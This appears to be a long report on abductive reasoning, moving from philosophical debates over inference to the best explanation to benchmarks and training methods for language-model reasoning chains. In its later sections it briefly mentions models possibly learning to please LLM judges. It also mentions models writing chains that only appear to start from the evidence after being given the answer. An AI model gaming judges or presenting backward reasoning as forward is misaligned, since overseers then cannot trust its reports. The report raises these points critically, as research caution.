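The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that loveliness, if anything, counts against truth, because an explanation that explains more must be more informative, and a more informative theory has more ways of being false. This is correct when one theory merely adds claims to another, since "Scott directed *Alien* and was born in South Shields" cannot be more probable than "Scott directed *Alien*". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that rival theories are seldom related like this. For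 example, Einstein's special relativity is generally regarded as a better explanation than Lorentz's theory of the ether, although the two make the same predictions and there is no clear sense in which Einstein's has more ways of being false.

It is also unclear how to measure understanding. Dellsén describes an objection that Elliott raised in 2021, using two explanations of why we can see very distant stars. One is that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and light travels at a constant speed. The other is that the universe is less than 10,000 years old and light used to travel much faster. Either would make the starlight perfectly understandable if true, so they seem equally good by Lipton's measure. But the second is plainly worse, because it conflicts with much of what we know and relies on a change in the speed of light that is adjusted to fit the observations.

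Most philosophers instead follow Harman in judging explanations by a list of virtues. Dellsén's list includes scope (how many different things a hypothesis explains), parsimony (how few new things it supposes to exist) and fit with existing knowledge. Probability theory can justify a preference for scope under certain conditions. Suppose H₁ and H₂ have equal priors and make one piece of evidence, E₁, equally probable, but only H₂ explains a second piece, E₂. Then

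P(H₂ | E₁, E₂) / P(H₁ | E₁, E₂) = P(E₂ | H₂, E₁) / P(E₂ | H₁, E₁)

H₂ is the better explanation if it makes E₂ more probable than H₁ does. One of Dellsén's examples is Darwin's argument for natural selection. The theory that God made different species for different regions could explain why animals differ on opposite sides of an ocean, but it gives no reason to expect a bat's wing to resemble a human hand. Common ancestry explains both. Van Fraassen would accept the mathematics but deny that rationality requires anyone to start with probabilities that favor Darwin.

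The case for parsimony is weaker. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, thought parsimony was useful in physics but could be dangerous in biology, where evolution has produced many complicated mechanisms. Dellsén concludes that the value of a virtue depends on the subject, which seems right. He illustrates a proposal by Marc Lange with a house where electronic devices have usually failed because of a single faulty part, so when the remote control stops working, a single fault is the more probable explanation. The preference for a simple explanation comes from experience with similar devices, and a preference for short reasoning chains would need the same support from experience with similar questions.

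### The best of a bad lot

Even a perfect method of ranking explanations can only rank the ones it is given. Van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), turned this into an objection to inference to the best explanation. His argument has four steps:

1. The inference selects the best hypothesis among those that people have proposed.
2. That hypothesis may be "the best of a bad lot", because the true one may not have occurred to anybody.
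3. To conclude that the best hypothesis is true, we therefore need a further premise, that the true hypothesis is probably among those proposed.
4. We could rely on this premise only if people had a special talent for thinking of true hypotheses, and we have no reason to assume that they do.

Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, stress in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997) that the objection does not depend on doubts about explanation. Even if the best of all possible explanations were always true, we would still need the further premise, because we choose only from the explanations we have come up with.

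To see how much an omission can matter, suppose a patient with symptoms O can have only one disease, and the doctor is considering two but has not thought of a third. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.08 for the first disease and 0.03 for the second. If the doctor treats these two as the only possibilities, the first has a probability of 0.08 / 0.11, or 73%.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior with two listed | Posterior with three listed |
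|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disease | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 73% | 31% |
| Second disease | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 27% | 12% |
| Third disease | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | not considered | 58% |

Including the third disease cuts the probability of the first from 73% to 31%, although nothing about the first disease or the symptoms has changed. The third disease is the most probable explanation despite having the lowest likelihood, because it is so much more common.

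The priors should have warned the doctor. The two listed diseases had a combined prior of only 0.15, which left 0.85 for everything else. Let q be the average probability that the unlisted possibilities give to the symptoms. The first disease then has a posterior of

0.08 / (0.11 + 0.85q)

This is 73% if q is 0 and about 8% if q is 1. It exceeds 50% only if q is below about 0.06. The doctor cannot easily estimate q without knowing what the unlisted possibilities are. Even the figure of 31% is correct only if nothing beyond the three diseases could have caused the symptoms.

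Lipton replied that people do have some talent for thinking of true hypotheses. Van Fraassen's objection grants, for the sake of argument, that scientists can rank hypotheses reliably. Lipton argued that they rank them using background theories, which must be mostly true for the ranking to be reliable. Scientists had to think of those theories too, so they must be reasonably good at coming up with true ones. This conclusion fits Peirce's belief that people have an instinct for guessing right.

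Dellsén gives a good answer to Lipton, which is that scientists can rank hypotheses correctly relative to false background theories. Geologists in the early twentieth century rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift partly because accepted geophysics implied that continents could not move so fast. Their ranking was sensible given that geophysics, and they reversed it after the geophysics changed. There are also historical examples of bad lots. Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a false theory of heredity before anyone proposed that chromosomes carry inherited traits.

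We could instead guarantee that the truth is on the list by adding "none of the above". Lipton suggested something similar, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "none of the above" makes no definite predictions, so it will rank low as an explanation even when it is true. In the doctor's case, it has a prior of 0.85 and a likelihood of q, which the doctor did not know.

Alan Musgrave and Lipton proposed changing the inference itself, so that the winning hypothesis should also be good enough in its own right. This would prevent us from accepting the best of a set of poor explanations, but nobody has given a clear standard for "good enough", and a false explanation can look very good. In the doctor's case, the first disease had a likelihood of 0.8, higher than that of the third disease, even though the third was the most probable.

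Theo Kuipers weakened the conclusion instead. He held that if a hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals, we may infer only that it is closer to the truth than they are. Dellsén has defended a similar conclusion, that the best explanation is more probable than its listed rivals. These weaker conclusions avoid the objection. In the example, the first disease is 8/3 times as probable as the second whether or not the doctor thinks of the third. But a comparison is often not enough to act on. Governments that want to cut carbon emissions need to know that human activity probably is warming the climate, not merely that this theory is better than the available alternatives.

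The most promising replies try to support the further premise with evidence. Dellsén argues that confidence in an explanation can grow gradually as it accounts for more evidence and as repeated attempts to find a better one fail. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, would allow the inference only to someone who already has certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. On either view, people can draw the inference only fairly late in an inquiry, so they can't move quickly from a few guesses to a belief. That delay seems acceptable, since the doctor's mistake was to stop after two guesses.

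### A bonus for explaining well

Van Fraassen considered whether explanation might affect how we adjust probabilities. Under Bayes's rule, after observing O and nothing else, a person's new probability for a hypothesis H should equal their old P(H | O). We could add a bonus for the hypothesis that explains O best. Van Fraassen argued that the resulting rule would be redundant if it always agreed with Bayes's rule and irrational to follow if it didn't, because a person who followed it would accept a series of bets that guaranteed a loss.

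Suppose that a woman thinks a patient has a 50% chance of developing a rash, and that if the rash appears, there is a 50% chance that he has measles. Measles would best explain a rash, so she plans to add a bonus and raise her probability to 60% if she sees one. A bookmaker who knows her plan offers her three bets:

- Now, she sells him a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if the patient has measles. They cancel the sale if no rash appears.
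- Now, she also bets $5 at even odds that the rash will appear.
- If the rash appears, she buys a similar $100 measles ticket from him for $60.

Each bet is fair by the probabilities she holds when she makes it. If the rash appears, the payouts on the two tickets cancel out, leaving her $10 down on the tickets, but she wins $5 on the side bet. If there is no rash, she loses only the side bet. Either way she is $5 poorer, and she could have known this from the start. Philosophers call such a series of bets a dynamic Dutch book.

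Lipton and others argue that explanation need not be redundant under a rule that agrees with Bayes's. Bayes's rule does not supply the priors, and often not the likelihoods either. Lipton suggested that people can use judgments about explanation to set these numbers, as Okasha's doctor could do in favoring the torn ligament. No bonus is then necessary, so the Dutch book does not arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the suggestion is vague. Someone who cares nothing for explanation might happen to give good explanations even higher priors than Lipton's follower does, and it is unclear what that person should change. This is a fair objection to the suggestion as a general rule, but explanation can still be useful to someone who has no better way to estimate the numbers.

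Igor Douven, who had co-written the 1997 defense of van Fraassen's critique, became the main advocate of the bonus for explanation. In 1999 he disputed the claim that the bonus must lead to a sure loss. Probabilities alone do not commit anyone to a bet, because people also need a rule for deciding which bets to take. Douven described a set of rules that includes the bonus and avoids the sure loss.

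He also denies, as Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms had before him, that exposure to such a loss would make the bonus irrational. A rule that could lose money to a clever bookmaker might still have advantages that outweigh the loss, and few people ever meet such a bookmaker. Douven's own rule starts from a complete set of competing hypotheses and multiplies each prior by its likelihood, as Bayes's rule does. It then adds a bonus b to the product for the best explanation and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For example, if two hypotheses have products of 0.3 and 0.2, Bayes's rule gives the first a probability of 60%. If the first is also the better explanation and b is 0.1, Douven's rule gives it 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%.

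Douven tested the rule in computer simulations in which artificial agents tossed a coin repeatedly to work out how biased it was. Dellsén reports that agents using the bonus tended to assign a high probability, such as 0.9, to the true bias much sooner than agents using Bayes's rule, but they also assigned high probabilities to false hypotheses more often. Coin tossing favors the bonus because the best explanation is obvious (for 681 heads in 1,000 tosses, it is the hypothesis whose bias is closest to 68.1%) and further tosses soon correct a mistake. In most of science, "best" is harder to define and new evidence is harder to get, so the simulations show only that the bonus can be worth having.

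### Ranking reasoning chains

A program that samples reasoning chains from a language model and keeps the best can choose only from the chains the model wrote. Bayes's theorem can rank these chains as it ranks diseases, but the program can repeat the doctor's error. Suppose a model answers the *Alien* question with a hundred chains, all of which go through either the filming location or a list of directors born in England. The program may give most of the probability to one of these, but it gives none to the chain through South Shields, however good that chain is.

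More sampling helps only if the model has a realistic chance of writing the missing chain. If it writes a certain chain once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance that independent attempts will all miss it is about 90% after 100 attempts (0.999¹⁰⁰) and about 37% after 1,000. Salimi and colleagues distinguish between generating explanations and selecting them. A model that does well on a test of picking the best explanation from a list may still be unable to write that explanation itself.

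Agreement among the sampled chains only partly protects against error. Dellsén suggests that when several explanations are about equally good, we should infer only what they have in common. The leading explanations of the origin of life, for instance, disagree about which nucleic acid came first but agree that it was a nucleic acid. Likewise, a step that appears in every good chain is safer to accept than any one complete chain. But the chains all come from the same model, so they may share a mistake or all omit the same possibility.

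How much the bad-lot objection matters depends on what the chain is for. If the evidence entails the answer and the task is to find a sufficient derivation, a checker can test each chain separately. A valid derivation remains valid even if the model failed to write better ones, and if every chain fails the test, the program can reject them all. But when a chain supplies a missing premise, or is meant to describe how somebody actually reasoned, a valid chain can still be wrong, and the model may never have written the right one.

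## How machines have inferred causes, plans and explanations

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have written programs that work backwards from an outcome. In the simplest case, the program looks for one hidden cause, such as a disease. Often it has to infer a combination of broken parts, a plan with several steps, or a set of facts that together explain an answer. Until about 2020, each kind of problem had its own programs. These are now mostly of historical interest, because a single language model can attempt all of these tasks from a written request. But their designers had to state exactly how to choose among explanations, so the older work shows what that choice involves.

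### Fault diagnosis

Early diagnostic programs matched symptoms to a list of known diseases or faults. In 1987, Raymond Reiter and, separately, Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams showed that a program could diagnose a device using only a description of how it works when nothing is broken.

A standard example is a circuit with three multipliers and two adders. Each multiplier receives 2 and 3, so each should produce 6. The first adder sums the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and the second sums those of multipliers 2 and 3, so both should show 12. Suppose the first shows 10 and the second shows 12.

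A fault in multiplier 1 or in the first adder would explain the first adder's reading of 10. A fault in multiplier 2 alone would not, because if it produced 4 instead of 6, both adders would show 10, and the second shows the normal 12. The normal reading is therefore as informative as the abnormal one. Multiplier 2 can be at fault only if multiplier 3 or the second adder is also faulty and the two errors cancel out. This leaves four minimal diagnoses, two with a single fault and two with a pair.

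If each part fails independently 1% of the time, any particular single fault is 99 times as probable as any particular pair, even before we allow for the coincidence of two errors canceling. De Kleer and Williams's program also chose the next measurement. Checking the output of multiplier 2 would help here. A reading of 6 points to multiplier 1 or the first adder, while 4 means that multiplier 2 is broken along with one of the parts that could have failed with it.

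Reiter's diagnoses only have to be consistent with the observation, whereas explanations under the logical definition given earlier have to entail it. For example, "Multiplier 1 is broken" does not entail a reading of 10, because a broken multiplier might produce anything.

### Weighted abduction

People who read a text also infer what the writer left out. One maintenance report reads "Disengaged compressor after lube-oil alarm." The reader has to infer that the alarm sounded, and that it is the kind that sounds when the pressure of the lubricating oil drops too low. In the late 1980s, Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues treated this kind of inference as abduction in *Interpretation as Abduction*. Their program tried to prove the content of a message from its stored knowledge. Where the proof had a gap, the program could assume the missing statement, but each assumption added a penalty. The best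 interpretation was the one whose proof had the lowest total penalty.

The cost of an assumption depended partly on the wording. Hobbs and colleagues suggested $10 for assuming that something described as "the compressor" exists, since "the" normally signals that the reader can already identify it. For "a compressor", they suggested only $1, because "a" normally introduces something new. Assuming only that the oil and the alarm in "lube-oil alarm" are somehow related cost $20, because it left the phrase uninterpreted.

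The program could also explain a statement by using a rule, and each condition in a rule had a weight. The example that Hobbs and colleagues worked through uses letters, but we can replace them with an engine and two rules:

- If the oil filter is clogged (0.6) and the alarm is switched on (0.6), the alarm sounds.
- If the oil filter is clogged (0.6) and the engine is under load (0.6), the engine overheats.

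Suppose a report states that the alarm sounded and the engine overheated, and that assuming either statement outright would cost $10. With a weight of 0.6, each condition in an explanation costs $6. Explaining the alarm alone takes two conditions and costs $12, so accepting it as a bare fact costs less. When the program explains both statements together, it counts the clogged filter only once, which lowers the total cost.

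| What the program assumes | Cost |
|---|---|
| The alarm sounded and the engine overheated, with no explanation of either | $10 + $10 = $20 |
| The filter is clogged, the alarm is on and the engine is under load | $6 + $6 + $6 = $18 |

The program infers the clogged filter. If it were already established that the alarm was on and the engine was under load, the explanation would cost only $6. The scheme thus favors explanations with wide scope, even though it has no separate rule about scope.

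Weights also determine how specific an explanation should be. If the weights in a rule add up to less than 1, explaining a statement always scores better than assuming it, which suits diagnosis. A doctor explaining chest pains needs a more specific answer than "chest pains", such as pneumonia. Weights that add up to more than 1 favor less specific explanations, which suits reading. If a text mentions a fluid, the reader usually shouldn't assume that it is lubricating oil unless something else in the text suggests it.

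The method's weakness is that its results depend on weights that nobody knew how to set. With weights of 0.7 instead of 0.6, the shared explanation would cost $21, and the program would no longer infer that the filter was clogged. Hobbs and colleagues thought the weights should in principle reflect probabilities, but they chose them by intuition, adjusted them on sample texts, and were still working out what they meant.

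*Interpretation As Abduction* (Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues, 1993), the longer journal version, calls the method "weighted abduction". Appelt and Pollack (1992) had already extended it from texts to behavior in *Weighted Abduction For Plan Ascription*, using the weights to compare explanations of a person's actions in terms of that person's beliefs and intentions.

### Plan recognition and inverse planning

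Plan recognition means inferring a person's goal and intended steps from the actions observed so far. Programs in the 1980s used logic to find plans that the observed actions could be part of. Later programs calculated how probable each plan was, which required figures for how often people with a given goal take each action. Programmers had to supply these figures or estimate them from large records of behavior.

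Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, derived the figures instead from the assumption that people pursue their goals fairly efficiently. A planning program can calculate what an efficient agent would do in a given environment to reach a given goal. Bayes's theorem then reverses the calculation:

P(Goal | Actions, Environment) is proportional to P(Actions | Goal, Environment) × P(Goal | Environment)

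The last term is the prior, and the planning program supplies the likelihood, P(Actions | Goal, Environment). In a maze, each step up, down or sideways costs 1 and each diagonal step costs √2, so the best route to a goal is the shortest. The model allows for agents that sometimes stray from this route by making the probability of a move proportional to e^(−β × cost). Here, cost is the total cost of reaching the goal by way of that move, and a higher β makes the agent more likely to choose the best move. With β = 2, an agent is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to choose a move that leads to a total cost of 5 as one that leads to a total cost of 6.

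In one experiment by Baker and colleagues, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze with three possible destinations. The researchers told them that the dots were intelligent aliens. After showing the path, the researchers marked an earlier point on it and asked how likely it was that the alien had each destination in mind at that moment. They then correlated the average ratings with the predictions of four models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the ratings.

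| Model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| The agent has one fixed goal | 0.57 |
| The agent has one fixed goal and may visit another place on the way | 0.58 |
| The agent's goal can change along the way | 0.95 |
| The goal is whatever the agent last moved towards (no planning involved) | 0.91 |

The fixed-goal models did badly because their answers stayed the same along a path, while people's answers changed. The last model, though only a rule of thumb, did almost as well as the best one. Planning mattered mainly where the latest steps were ambiguous but the earlier route was not. In a related experiment by Baker and colleagues, the shortest way to B in some mazes led through a gap in a wall. When the agent went around the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even while its latest steps suited both. An agent heading for B would have used the gap. Baker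 and colleagues' planning models reproduced this inference, but the rule of thumb did not.

These correlations measure how well each model predicts what people infer, not whether people are right. The experimenters generated every path by picking one destination and one route. When an alien went around the wall and then turned towards B, people reasonably concluded that its goal had changed, but B had been its destination from the start.

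Each step on an agent's path is evidence about its goal, and so is each turn it didn't take. An answer such as "England" comes with no such path, but a record of the searches someone made before answering would be similar. For example, a search for Ridley Scott's birthplace is hard to explain if the person was reasoning from the filming location.

### Explanations for science questions

The closest precursor to reconstructing reasoning from a known answer is WorldTree, a dataset that Peter Jansen and colleagues released in 2018. It explains the answers to about 1,700 elementary science exam questions. Each explanation is a set of facts chosen from a store of roughly 5,000. For example, if the question asks which object conducts electricity and the answer is a copper spoon, the explanation might consist of "copper is a metal" and "metals conduct electricity". Explanations range in length from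 one fact to 16.

A 2019 competition used WorldTree to test whether programs could rebuild these explanations. Each program received a question with its correct answer and had to rank the facts in the store so that those in the reference explanation came as near the top as possible. In this report's notation, the program was given x and y and had to pick out the facts for z from a store that contained e along with thousands of irrelevant statements. Programs were scored by mean average precision, which is 1 if every ranking puts all the reference facts first, and the best program scored 0.56.

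EntailmentBank, which Bhavana Dalvi and colleagues released in 2021, arranges the facts in a tree that shows how they lead to the answer. Two or more facts at the bottom combine to give an intermediate conclusion, which combines with other facts or conclusions until the tree reaches the answer, written as a full sentence. In the spoon example, "the spoon is made of copper" and "copper is a metal" give "the spoon is made of metal", and adding "metals conduct electricity" gives the answer. The task had three versions, in which the program received only the relevant facts, the relevant facts mixed with irrelevant ones, or a whole collection that it had to search. Even in the easiest version, a fine-tuned language model produced a completely correct tree only about 35% of the time, and it did far worse when it had to search.

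The people who wrote the reference explanations in both datasets already knew the answers. Their explanations are sufficient to derive the answers but do not record how any pupil or program reached them. The scoring still treats each reference explanation as the one to recover, so a program that finds a different valid explanation can lose marks.

### Choosing an explanation and writing one

Language models do better at choosing an explanation from a list than at writing one. The survey by Salimi and colleagues, published in April 2026, divides abduction into these two stages and reports tests of eleven models. The clearest comparison comes from DDXPlus, a collection of simulated patients. GPT-5.4, the strongest model on this test, put the right disease among its first three choices 98.7% of the time when it had a list of diseases to rank, compared with 63% when it had to name the diseases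 itself.

In November 2026, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues published a larger test, *AbductionBench*, which combines 27 datasets from ten fields, including medicine, detective stories, formal logic and computer faults. They tested eight language models, none among the strongest then available, on 50 problems from each dataset. In one dataset, ART, models see the beginning and end of a short story and must say what happened in between. Their average accuracy was 84.5% when they picked an explanation from a list and 38.2% when they wrote their own. On a second dataset, about everyday causes and effects, the corresponding figures were 82.8% and 47.5%.

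Some of this gap comes from the marking. A language model compared each written explanation with a single reference, so an equally good but different explanation could count as wrong. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with puzzles in which a model has to find the rule behind some examples. Suppose an unknown rule turns 1, 10 and 100 into 1. The rule might be to reverse the digits, to divide the number by itself or always to answer 1. All three fit the examples, but they can give different results for other numbers. Across four sets of such puzzles, *GEAR* found that marking against a single reference rejected around 80% of equally plausible hypotheses.

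One proposal is to score a set of hypotheses without comparing them to a reference. Each hypothesis should fit the examples, make predictions for many new cases, and differ from the others in those predictions. This works well when a hypothesis is a short computer program that can run on new inputs. It is harder to apply to a reasoning chain in ordinary language, since two chains that lead to the same answer may not differ in their predictions.

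Writing out a chain of thought helped the models on some tests and hurt them on others. According to *AbductionBench*, it helped most when the explanation followed from a series of premises. On a test of formal logic called NeuLR, it raised the accuracy of one small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, from 13.3% to 68%. But on another logic test, where models had to propose a hypothesis under constraints, it cut the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B from 40% to 2.7%. Within a dataset, longer chains also tended to go with wrong answers, but length may not have caused the errors, since harder problems may lead to longer chains.

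### Abduction compared with deduction and induction

In their survey, Salimi and colleagues also pooled results from three earlier studies to compare the three kinds of inference. Median accuracy was 79.96% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. Models that did well on deduction often did poorly on abduction. These figures are only a rough guide, because the tests differed in many ways besides the kind of inference and many of the models are now old. Salimi and colleagues advise caution for similar reasons.

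Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, made a more controlled comparison. They wrote 216 abductive problems in the form of Peirce's bean example, then swapped the observation and the hypothesis in each to make 216 deductive problems from the same words. Without worked examples, GPT-4 solved 72% of the deductive problems and 42% of the abductive ones. Each problem had three options, so guessing would have scored about 33%.

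Half of the abductive problems had no good explanation among the options, and the right response was to say so. GPT-4 got none of these right without worked examples. The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may well do better. The error is still relevant here because asking for the reasoning behind an answer implies that there is some. If the evidence does not support the answer, a model should report that instead of writing a chain of reasoning.

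### Revising a first hypothesis

In most tests, the model receives all the evidence at once, but doctors and investigators usually get it piece by piece. *AbductionBench* therefore distinguishes three kinds of task. In a static task, the model has all the evidence from the start. In a passive task, the evidence arrives in a fixed order, and the model can change its hypothesis after each piece. In an interactive task, the model decides what to ask or test next.

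The one passive task is about cyberattacks. In each case, the model has to name a group of hackers from 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, such as the group's motives, techniques and past attacks. The evidence arrives over four to six turns, and the model names a group after each turn. In 78.5% of the 400 runs, it gave the same name every time. Only seven runs changed from a wrong name to the right one, and two changed from the right name to a wrong one.

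The models usually kept their first answer, even though it was usually wrong. In 314 runs the answer never changed, but the final answer was right in only 79 of the 400 runs. So in at least 235 runs, the model repeated a wrong name to the end. Frequent changes did not help the smallest model, which changed its answer in 48% of its runs and never found the right group.

Salimi and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence, but the models may instead have had too little knowledge of the groups to recognize them from any amount of evidence. Giving the same models all the evidence at once would help show which is right, because models that were only anchoring should then do better. The researchers had also switched off the models' built-in reasoning for these runs, or set it to the minimum, so they might revise their explanations more readily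 in normal use.

The interactive tasks, most of them medical, showed a related weakness. As a run went on, a smaller share of the model's questions and tests was relevant to the right answer. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, that share fell from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last one measured. Some of this decline arises because easy cases end early, leaving only hard ones at the later steps.

### Written chains as outputs

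*AbductionBench* also examines the reasoning chains that models wrote for the static tasks. A separate language model split each chain into steps and rated features such as how much of the evidence the chain used and whether it compared rival explanations. Salimi and colleagues treat the chains as outputs, not as records of the computation that produced the answers. They also do not conclude that no reasoning took place when a model answers without writing a chain.

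This limits what the ratings can show, but they still help to distinguish chains that end in right answers from those that end in wrong ones. Chains with right answers used more evidence (0.72 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1) and compared the candidates more thoroughly (0.62 against 0.52). Chains with wrong answers contained more unresolved contradictions from the first steps onward. The largest difference was in the share of helpful steps (0.72 against 0.19), but it means little because the rater knew the right answer when deciding which steps were helpful.

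The ratings also covered direction, meaning whether a chain moves from the evidence to an explanation or from an explanation to supporting evidence. Direction scores were almost identical for right answers (0.70) and wrong ones (0.69).

### Rewarding the chain as well as the answer

If good chains of reasoning use the evidence, training might directly encourage models to use it. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues tried this in *CEDAR-GRPO* (August 2026) with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each problem, here four, and a program scores them. The program then adjusts the model to make responses that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable.

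The reward for a response is the average of three scores:

R = (r_correct + r_coverage + r_direction) / 3

The first is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the second, another language model lists the details of the observation and calculates what fraction of them the chain addresses. For the third, the same model gives 1 if the chain reasons from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and reasons back to the evidence, and 0.5 if it mixes the two.

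One problem from ART shows what these scores are meant to encourage. Brad gazes into a fountain, then walks away whistling happily, and the model must choose whether he made a wish on a shooting star or with a penny. A model trained only on correct answers chose the shooting star, with the made-up explanation that Brad had seen its reflection in the water. The output of the model trained with all three scores stated that people throw coins into fountains, and it chose the penny.

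Training with this formula can favor a well-explained wrong answer over a badly explained right one. A wrong answer scores (0 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.67, if its chain covers every detail and runs in the right direction, while a right answer scores only 0.33 if its chain covers no details and runs backwards.

Even so, the method raised accuracy. The researchers trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,400 problems and tested them on 11 tasks not used in training. All four models improved on all 11 tasks, by 7.4 percentage points on average. They also beat versions trained only on correct answers, by an average of 2.7 points. The largest gain was 30.8 points, on murder mysteries, but training on correct answers alone had produced 30 of those points.

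Further comparisons on two of the models help show where the gains came from. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on artificially written chains | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Reward for correct answers only | +5.9 | +3.8 |
| Reward for correctness and coverage | +6.4 | +4.3 |
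| Reward for correctness and direction | +6.3 | +3.9 |
| Reward for all three | +8.2 | +7.3 |
| Reward for correct answers only, on general reasoning problems | −0.8 | −1.7 |

Coverage and direction each added about half a point or less when used alone, but together they added 2 to 4 points. Salimi and colleagues call them complementary but do not explain why the combination adds so much more than its parts. That direction adds little alone fits the finding that it hardly differs between right and wrong chains.

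It is also unclear whether the models improved at abduction in particular. Four of the 11 tasks were controls that do not require abduction, and Qwen3-4B gained about 7 points on those, compared with about 9 on the other seven. Training on abductive problems mattered, since similar training on general reasoning problems made both models slightly worse, but what the models learned seems to have helped well beyond abduction.

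In the 7-billion-parameter model, the chains' coverage also rose from 33.1% to 52.9% and their direction score from 0.21 to 0.60. But language models judged the chains both during training and afterwards, so part of the rise may come from the model learning to produce what such judges score highly. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and recommend checks by people. The gains in accuracy do not have this problem, because they depend only on the final answers.

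### Asking a model to reconstruct a chain

A model that reconstructs the reasoning behind a known answer still has to write the steps. Models have been better at deduction than at forming hypotheses, so people who build training data should check the premises a model adds more carefully than how it arranges the facts it was given.

Since models choose explanations better than they write them, it makes sense to sample several chains of reasoning and have a model pick the best. Test scores probably overstate how well this works, because a typical test includes the right explanation among its options. When none of the sampled chains is right, a model may still pick one, as GPT-4 did with the syllogisms.

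The order in which evidence arrives may also matter. A model that reconstructs a trajectory, searching for documents and reading them one at a time, could settle on an explanation after the first document and keep it. To guard against this, researchers can show the model all the evidence before it writes anything, or have it start again whenever a new document arrives. Showing all the evidence first is possible when someone has already marked the relevant passages, as in the data used by the EviPath method.

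Rewarding a chain of reasoning for moving from evidence to answer offers less protection than it might seem to, because the judge has only the finished text. A model given the answer can still write a chain that begins with the evidence and appears to reach the answer only at the end. When the answer is known, it is more useful to check how much of the relevant evidence the chain covers, since a chain that omits half of it is suspect whether it was built from the evidence or from the answer.

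The table also shows that training a model on reconstructed chains can worsen its performance. Salimi and colleagues had to generate chains artificially for the comparison with fine-tuning, because many of their problems came without any. Imitating those chains left both models slightly worse than before, while rewarding correct answers to problems from the same collection improved them. The comparison tested only one method on a small set of problems, and better chains might have given a better result. But it shows that adding steps to questions and answers does not by itself make the data more useful.

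## Building reasoning chains from an answer and its evidence

Fine-tuning on artificially written chains slightly harmed both models in Salimi and colleagues' comparison. Li and colleagues got much better results with EviPath, a method they released in September 2025. EviPath gives a language model a question, its answer and the supporting evidence, and has it write a trajectory that connects them. They used these trajectories to train retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) agents, which are language models that search for information, often several times, and answer from what they find.

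The questions came from three datasets, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. Like the question about *Alien*, they usually take two or more facts to answer. Each comes with its answer, the supporting facts and some irrelevant ones, but no record of how someone might search for the answer. Li and colleagues call filling this gap an abductive task. The question and its answer are the observation, the evidence is given, and the trajectory is a hypothesis about how to get from the question to the answer.

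### How EviPath writes a trajectory

An EviPath agent has two parts. The *planner* divides the question into smaller ones and decides what to search for, and the *executor* answers each smaller question from the search results. A larger model, Llama 3.1-70B, writes example trajectories for both. For the *Alien* question, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The writer receives the question, the answer "England" and the three facts, and produces a plan. Who directed *Alien*? Where was that person born? In which country is that place?
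2. It then acts out the plan in rounds. In each round it writes a thought, such as that it needs to find the director first, followed by one or more search queries.
3. No real search takes place. The writer answers each sub-question from the supplied evidence, for example with "Ridley Scott directed *Alien*."
4. A program compares that sentence with each supporting fact and marks those whose meaning is close enough, or the closest one if none passes the threshold.
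5. The writer composes the executor's chain. It begins with the sub-question, picks the marked fact out of a longer list that also contains irrelevant facts, such as the film's composer, and ends with the answer to the sub-question.
6. When no sub-questions remain, the planner's part ends with "England".

Li and colleagues turned the results into dialogues that alternate the agent's thoughts and queries with what the searches return. They produced 265,000 trajectories from training sets of about 278,000 questions, then fine-tuned smaller models on the dialogues. In these dialogues the planner starts from the question alone, so it has to learn to write the plan without the answer that the original writer had.

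In simplified form, the writer produces

planner's thought in round i = f(trajectory so far, y, e)

executor's answer to sub-question qᵢ = f(qᵢ, e)

The final answer y appears only in the planner's formula. The executor's answers are ordinary deductions from the evidence, so only the planning could be abductive.

### How much the trajectories helped

Li and colleagues measured exact match, the percentage of answers that are identical to the reference answer. Their agent, built on Llama 3.1-8B, averaged 63.1 across the three datasets. Among the other systems in their main comparison, the best average was 48.4, from Mujica-MyGO, a search agent trained with reinforcement learning.

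| System | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B without training | 19.5 | 6.2 | 57.6 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1-70B without training | 31.0 | 13.1 | 84.6 | 42.9 |
| Mujica-MyGO | 41.5 | 26.1 | 77.6 | 48.4 |
| EviPath, only the executor trained | 41.6 | 27.6 | 45.2 | 38.1 |
| EviPath, only the planner trained | 48.9 | 31.2 | 86.1 | 55.4 |
| EviPath, trajectories written without the supporting facts | 51.8 | 34.0 | 91.1 | 59.0 |
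| EviPath, full method | 53.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 63.1 |

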